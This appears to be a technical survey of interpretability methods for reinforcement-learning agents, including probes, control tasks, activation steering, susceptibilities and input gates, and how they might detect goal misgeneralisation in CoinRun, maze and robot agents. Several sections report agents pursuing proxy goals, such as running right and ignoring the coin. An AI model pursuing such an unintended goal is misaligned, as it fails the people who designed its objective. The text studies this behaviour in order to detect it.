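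Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The agent never touches most squares again, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". To correct for this, the researchers used a score that gives each possible answer equal weight. Probes on the agent's memory far outperformed probes on the raw board, which is good evidence that the network had computed something about the agent's future moves.

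*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* made the same comparison and got a different result. It studied an agent with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted candidate goals with high accuracy, but so did probes on the raw observation, because the map and the inventory often make the best next step obvious. The researcher concluded that the agent does not represent these goals linearly, which is a little stronger than the comparison allows. Equal scores mean that the probes give no evidence of computation beyond what is already in the observation, but the network could still represent the goals.

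A probe on the raw observation always recovers an input feature perfectly, so a probe on the activations can never do better. Probing is therefore a poor way to check a gate directly.

A random layer with an activation function also computes many new quantities by accident, so the first checkpoint is another baseline. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applies this idea to language models trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. It refits probes for board properties across checkpoints and labels a score "flat" if it does not trend upward. A high but flat score is not evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model the property.

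### Random labels

A flexible probe can also learn a task that the network has not solved. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from language-model activations. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

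| Probe | Real task (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the largest could have done much of it by memorising words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity, which accounts for the control, was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

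The control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when applied to a randomly initialised model than to a trained one. A researcher who probes an agent throughout training should therefore repeat the control at every checkpoint. Otherwise, rising probe accuracy may only mean that the activations for different observations have become easier to tell apart.

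Shuffling an agent's labels step by step would make them jump abruptly from one step to the next, as it does in removal tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a better control, which swaps the labels of whole sequences. On a yes-or-no task, the control probes' accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent, while the real probes reached almost 100 per cent. For the thermostat, the equivalent is to pair the activations from one winter's day with the temperatures from another.

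### Steering along the probe's direction

A probe can pass all these checks and still find something that the network never uses. To test for use, a researcher can change the activations so that the probe's reading moves from its current value to a chosen one:

h′ = h + (chosen value − current value) / |v|² · v.

If the network uses the quantity as the probe reads it, its actions should change as though the quantity had really changed.

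Bush and colleagues tried a simpler version, changing the Sokoban agent's memory by adding the probe's weights for the desired answer. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. Depending on the layer, the intervention made it walk the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when adding random vectors of similar size. For boxes, the rates were 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent.

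Bush and colleagues also refitted the probes at 50 checkpoints, one for every million steps of early training. At checkpoints where the probes scored higher, the agent solved more extra levels when given five steps to "think" before moving. The agent behaves more erratically early in training, which makes its future moves harder to predict from any source. Part of the rise in probe scores may therefore come from steadier behaviour, a problem the steering results do not have.

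In Craftax, steering along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals, but transplanting weights from retrained copies redirected its behaviour. The researcher trained the copies on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then moved some of their changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the copy. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* interprets these weights as closer to reflexes than to a plan.

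*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in a model that controls robots using camera images and written instructions. A linear probe predicted how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95, and much larger probes still did far better on real labels than on shuffled ones. But when the researchers changed "pear" to "apple" in the instruction, the probe's output barely changed, so it was probably estimating progress from the images alone. Training a probe on changed instructions fixed this but lowered R² to 0.33. The researchers also tried to steer the model by shifting the activations in the first of its 18 layers, but the outputs of probes on later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not move towards those of a later stage of the task.

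Failed steering is weaker evidence than successful steering, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The probe signal was clearest at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect, and the same intervention began to influence the output near layer 36. A low probe score does not rule out influence either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing some middle-layer activations in image models changed how many objects the models counted, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

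Decoding a quantity from a network may not be enough to show that the policy can make full use of it. In the maze used by Shchendrigin and colleagues, symbols could reverse the initial cue, cancel the next symbol or repeat the last one. A probe recovered the initial cue from the network's recurrent state with 98 per cent accuracy. Cutting off the agents' separate memory still lowered the success rate by 0.28, so the trained policy could not make full use of the cue without that memory.

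### Landmarks in a maze

Researchers can also score single units without fitting a probe. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an invisible target in a maze where a pink wall blocked a shortcut in some episodes. At 36 checkpoints, they ran each agent through 50 episodes with the wall and 50 without it, from the same starting positions. For each of the 64 units in the agent's memory layer, they mapped its average activity across the maze under both conditions. A unit's landmark sensitivity was the size of the difference between its two maps.

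Average sensitivity fell while the units were developing stable responses to location, then rose. The early fall was smaller in agents that encountered the wall more often. Agents for which the shortcut was often open saw the wall less but learned to use the shortcut sooner, and by the end they had the higher sensitivity. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a landmark strengthens its representation more than just seeing it does. However, removing the pink wall also opens the shortcut, so the score cannot separate the effects of the two. The memory layer feeds both actor and critic, so some of the sensitivity may affect only the critic.

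An agent that changes its route also changes what it sees, which can alter activations even if the network processes each observation as before. Liu and Borisyuk checked for this problem in another of their measures, the separation between the layer's activity before the agent took the shortcut and its activity before the agent took the long way round. They replayed one agent's recorded actions through all the networks, and the separation still grew over training. In agents trained with the shortcut open 80 per cent of the time, the separation kept growing after shortcut use had levelled off at about 90 per cent.

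### Susceptibilities

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) examined such late changes more closely using susceptibilities, which need no probe. A susceptibility describes how one part of a network responds when a particular starting state becomes slightly more common.

The calculation uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. The researcher makes many copies of the trained agent that differ slightly in the weights of one layer, favouring copies that still perform well. For each copy, the researcher computes the rise in regret under the usual mix of starting states, and how much higher the regret would be if every episode began in state s. Then

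susceptibility = −Cov(rise in regret, regret from s − regret under the usual mix).

Suppose three copies have rises of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their regret from s is higher by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The covariance is about 0.007, so the susceptibility is −0.007. Making s more common would penalize the worst copies more and leave a narrower set of good ones, which Elliott and colleagues interpret as the layer becoming effectively simpler. A positive value means the layer becomes more complex. A value far from zero in either direction suggests that the layer matters for states like s.

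They applied this to an agent that moves a mouse towards cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of training episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent learned in three phases, and the spread of the susceptibilities, averaged over ten runs, changed from phase to phase.

| Stage of training | Behaviour | Spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
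| Phase 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 0.00035 |
| Phase 2 | heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.0031 |
| Start of phase 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0.0119 |
| End of phase 3 | the same | 0.0022 |

In phase 1, the layers that process the image accounted for only 1.2 per cent of the variation in susceptibilities, as we would expect of a policy that does not use the image. They dominated from phase 2 onwards. A few starting states also stood out in phase 1, although the agent never reached the cheese from them. When Elliott and colleagues removed those states from training, the share of runs that reached phase 3 fell from 91 to 67 per cent. Removing the mirror-image states at the opposite corner lowered it only to 89 per cent.

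During phase 3, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, but the spread of susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold in a typical run. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network first handled some directions with simpler machinery than others and then gradually removed the difference. Their steering tests, however, show that some of the difference remained after susceptibilities could no longer detect it. In agents trained with the cheese always in a random place, one or two directions stood out in the susceptibilities early in phase 3 in 80 of 101 runs, and it took a larger push on the activations to turn the mouse away from the cheese in those directions. By the end of training, such directions stood out in only 2 of 97 runs, but the ones that had stood out earlier still resisted steering.

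The method takes a lot of computation, because each altered copy needs its own estimate of regret. Elliott and colleagues could compute regret exactly on their small grid, which would be impossible in most environments. Their result is still relevant to gate curves, because a gate can also move late in training without a change in behaviour.

### A gate, saliency and a probe on one agent

Suppose the thermostat's room has a window. Opening it changes the temperature by one degree a minute, upwards on warm days and downwards on cold ones, equally often. With the window shut, the temperature stays almost constant from one minute to the next. The agent observes a window sensor, thermometer A's current reading and its reading a minute ago. If T is the current temperature minus 20, the agent heats whenever the following score is positive:

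score = −T − 4 × (1 if the window is open, 0 if it is shut).

In a room three degrees too cold, the score is 3 with the window shut and −1 with it open.

At an early checkpoint, the network gets the state of the window from the sensor, through a gate of 0.8 and a weight of −5. By a later checkpoint, the weight behind the sensor's gate is zero, and the network gets the same information from the thermometer. One hidden unit is active when the temperature has risen and another when it has fallen, and their sum is 1 if the window is open and 0 if shut. The agent's actions are the same at both checkpoints.

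| Measurement | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on the window sensor | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Saliency of the window sensor | 4 | 0 |
| R² of a probe for "window open" | 1 | 1 |
| R² of a new probe, with the sensor's gate closed by hand | 0 | 1 |

The saliency of zero shows that the gate's fall is not harmless rescaling. The agent still responds to the window, although these two measurements together suggest that it has stopped. The saliency of the earlier thermometer reading rises from 0 to 4 while the window is open, but this could also happen if the agent had begun to forecast the temperature. The first probe alone suggests that nothing has changed. We need the gate, the saliency and the probe on the disconnected sensor together to see that the network has replaced the sensor with its own calculation.

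A linear probe on the two raw thermometer readings would have an R² of 0 because the rises and falls cancel out, so the later network must do the calculation. Steering shows that the agent uses the result. In the cold room with the window open, moving the probe's reading from 1 to 0 raises the score from −1 to 3, and the heater comes on.

The change affects how the agent behaves when a device fails. If the window sensor jams at "shut", the early agent heats a room with an open window, while the later agent is unaffected. But if thermometer A's reading starts to flicker by a degree each minute, the later agent reacts as if the window were open and leaves the heating off until the room is more than four degrees too cold.

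## From the features an agent uses to the goal it has learned

Knowing which inputs an agent uses is not enough to determine its goal, because agents with different goals often need the same inputs. This would be true even if gate curves were perfectly accurate, with a fixed gate on the actor at zero exactly when its feature had no effect on the agent's actions. An engineer could then list the inputs the agent used at any moment of training, but not what it used them for.

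### Goal misgeneralisation

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something that was only correlated with reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

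An agent that died or got stuck would have lost its skills, which is a different failure. To tell these failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some unknown goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule without a goal. If the reward is low and the path is more probable on average under the first assumption, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 when its path led to where the target had been during training, and 0.07 when it got stuck after the starting point changed.

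The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward. The definition also refers only to behaviour, so even a perfect record of an agent's inputs is indirect evidence about its goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that pursuing the wrong goal can be almost optimal in training if it rarely calls for different behaviour from the right one. If one level in 1,000 had a misplaced coin, an agent that ignored coins would lose at most about 0.1 per cent of the available reward. But Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this failure in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned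 to find coins anywhere.

The failure was harder to remove in a maze game. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese in larger and larger regions around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### What open and closed gates imply

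Imagine a version of CoinRun in which the agent observes a short list of named features. Three possible goals would need the following inputs.

| Feature | Collect the coin | Move right | Stop at the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of obstacles and enemies | needed | needed | needed |
| Position of the coin | needed if the coin moves | not needed | not needed |
| Distance to the end wall | not needed | not needed | needed |

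Open gates on the obstacles and enemies fit all three goals. A closed gate on the coin's position can count against coin-seeking. It rules out an agent that reliably finds coins in a given set of levels if four conditions hold:

1. The gate is on the actor and blocks the feature completely, so large weights behind it cannot compensate.
2. The coin's position varies across those levels enough to call for different actions.
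3. Nothing else that the agent observes or remembers reveals where the coin is.
4. The agent has stopped learning, so the gate cannot reopen.

The second and third conditions do not hold in the training levels, where an agent with a closed coin gate can collect every coin by heading for the wall. An engineer who sees the closed gate can predict, before running a test, that the agent will find coins only by accident once they are moved. Someone could still describe the agent as seeking coins under the mistaken belief that they are always next to walls. The gate doesn't show which description is better, but both lead to the same prediction.

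An open gate on the coin's position shows only that moving the coin would change the agent's actions in some situation. The agent might approach the coin, avoid it or use it as a landmark. The coin and the wall also provide the same information in training, so the coin's gate may be open by chance.

Suppose an engineer thinks an agent is equally likely to have learned to seek the coin or to move right. Suppose also that the coin gate is open in all coin-seekers and in 40 per cent of the agents that move right. Finding the coin gate open raises the probability of coin-seeking from 50 to 71 per cent, while finding it closed lowers the probability to zero. Finding the obstacle gate open leaves the probability at 50 per cent, because both kinds of agent need that input.

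In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, Keys and Chests, even a complete set of gates would probably not reveal the failure. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest, but only opening chests earns a reward. The researchers trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests would also need the positions of the keys and chests.

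### Different goals in the actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

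In the version with named features, a gate trained on the critic's loss could therefore stay open for the end wall, just as the thermostat's gate could stay open for the outdoor temperature. An engineer who assumed that this gate described the policy would wrongly expect the agent to stop at the wall.

### When a colour channel determines the choice

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests it had learned the target's colour and not its shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a more specific explanation, based on more than 1,000 agents trained in simpler mazes.

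The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids. A red line on a black background does not appear in the green grid, so an agent that detects its target through that grid cannot detect the line and will go for the yellow gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, changing only the random seed. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, those that had a preference were split roughly evenly between the two. These preferences accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line.

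Fixed gates could have helped here, with one gate for each of the three colour grids, because the grids keep the same meaning from one maze to the next while individual pixels do not. A closed red gate would show that the agent could not pursue a red line on a black background, and the gate curves could show when each agent settled on a colour.

Gates might also explain one of the unusual agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. It may have detected its target mainly through the blue grid, where a yellow line is invisible, and a gate on that grid could have tested this. But another agent, trained on yellow lines, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. It may have learned something about shape, which a programmer could not gate because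 shape is not a separate input.

### Predicting goals from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from the goals it had trained on. Their agents navigated 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others switched to a second goal after three million steps. The researchers trained 108 agents this way and another 190 with a worthless object also present in at least one stage. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

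In the agents trained without worthless objects, shape generally influenced preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's colour-channel results suggest the opposite, but they used smaller images and different networks and mazes. Neither result is likely to hold in general.

Early goals also had lasting effects. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the second goal's other feature became less attractive. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond before a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

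Brown and Young explain these effects with a method called *latent policy gradients*, which simulates training using 10 numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until their sum reaches a target, which we can set at 2.

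| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. The agent then prefers a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its most recent goal was a cross.

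The full method lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature affect the value of another. With the rates Brown and Young fitted, and values starting at zero, training on a red cross would put about two thirds of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond would put slightly more than half on the colour.

Using 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy was 79.0 per cent. A version that used only the last goal scored 77.3 per cent on the first measure, so earlier training mattered. A version that left out the order of the goals scored 87.1 per cent, so order added little overall.

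Versions fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the preferences of agents with two goals much better than chance. However, the researchers used only one seed for each sequence of goals, so some of the remaining errors may reflect differences between seeds, which no method based only on training history could predict.

Suppose these agents had observed a list of each object's position, colour and shape. If every training maze contained only a red cross, the colour and shape features would never change. After centring, they would always be zero, so their gates and the weights on those features would receive no gradient. The gates would stay at 0.5, and the agent could reach its goal using position alone. Its choice between two new objects would then depend partly on weights that training never changed.

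A gate curve would be more useful if the maze also contained a worthless object that differed from the goal only in shape. The curve could then show when the agent began to use shape and whether the gate stayed open after the goal changed. It could not show which shape the agent preferred, because an agent that seeks diamonds and one that avoids them both need to know which object is a diamond. Letting the agent choose between two objects at each checkpoint would measure its preference directly.

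### One set of channels for several targets

The image-processing layers of these networks consist of *channels*, each of which applies a single detector across the whole image. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examined one of the agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner. Changing a single activation could draw the agent to a chosen spot nearby, most reliably in the upper right of the maze.

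*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that many channels in the last image-processing layer of the same network indicated a direction to move. Following these directions led to the cheese when it was in the top right region, but often led to the top right even when the cheese was elsewhere. In the training mazes, the channels were therefore compatible with either goal.

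A 2026 study looked at an agent with several targets in the game Heist, where it collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and then a gem. The researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the network's activity as the agent approached. The same channels responded to all four objects. Their activity rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two layers, but at a different level for each object.

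In a maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52 per cent of the time. Most of these results come from a single checkpoint, and such changes may not work the way the network normally switches between targets.

If the agent instead observed the position of each key and the gem as named features, it would need all of them at some point in a full level. Fixed gates on these features would all be open, with the same values whether the agent was heading for the blue key or the green one. A conditional mask could open for one key at a time, but only if training favored hiding the others.

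### Pixels and text

A fixed gate is informative only if its input keeps the same meaning. Each image in Brown and Young's mazes has 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. The goal can be in any open cell, so every pixel's gate would have to stay open. The 49,152 open gates would show little about which objects the agent uses. Senapati and Hanna limit their method to tasks where the same inputs are irrelevant at every step.

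Conditional masks can follow objects around an image, but they may behave differently in new levels, where goals that led to the same behavior in training can lead to different behavior. Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of several games and tested them on other levels. In Dodgeball, an agent with a pixel mask like that of Grooten and colleagues focused mainly on its surroundings in a training level, but in a new level it also used parts of the image with no apparent meaning. It scored 4.9 on average in new levels, compared with 3.9 for an agent without a mask and 11.0 for an agent with masks on the connections inside the network.

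Text is also hard to gate. A language model receives a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the same position can hold "coin" in one prompt and "not" in another, so a gate on a position would not correspond to a fixed feature. A separate gate for each token in the vocabulary would not distinguish an agent that collects coins from one that leaves them alone, because "collect the coin" and "ignore the coin" both require the model to use the word "coin".

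Researchers therefore tend to study larger agents through their internal activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) fitted probes to the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The probes recovered the positions of the agent and its goal on a grid most accurately from a middle layer. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) traced a language model's tool use after reinforcement learning to one learned pattern in its activations.

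Such patterns do not necessarily control the goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined models that control robots using images and written instructions. In one model, 20 of the 1,024 activations in a layer were enough to identify the goal. When these 20 were replaced with values from a different task, the robot still completed its original task every time in three pairs of tasks, and 67 per cent of the time in a fourth.

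A programmer could put gates on internal activations too, but what an activation represents can change during training. If a gate's value fell, the agent might have stopped using some information, or the information might have moved to other units.

Fixed gates may be more useful when each one controls a whole source of input. A robot could have one gate for its camera, one for its joint sensors and one for its written instructions, with noise replacing whatever a gate removes. If the instruction gate were fully closed, the robot could not be following its instructions, although it might still do the right task when the scene made the task obvious. An open gate would show that the instructions affected the robot's actions, but not that the robot obeyed them, because a robot that did the opposite of what it was told would also need the instructions.
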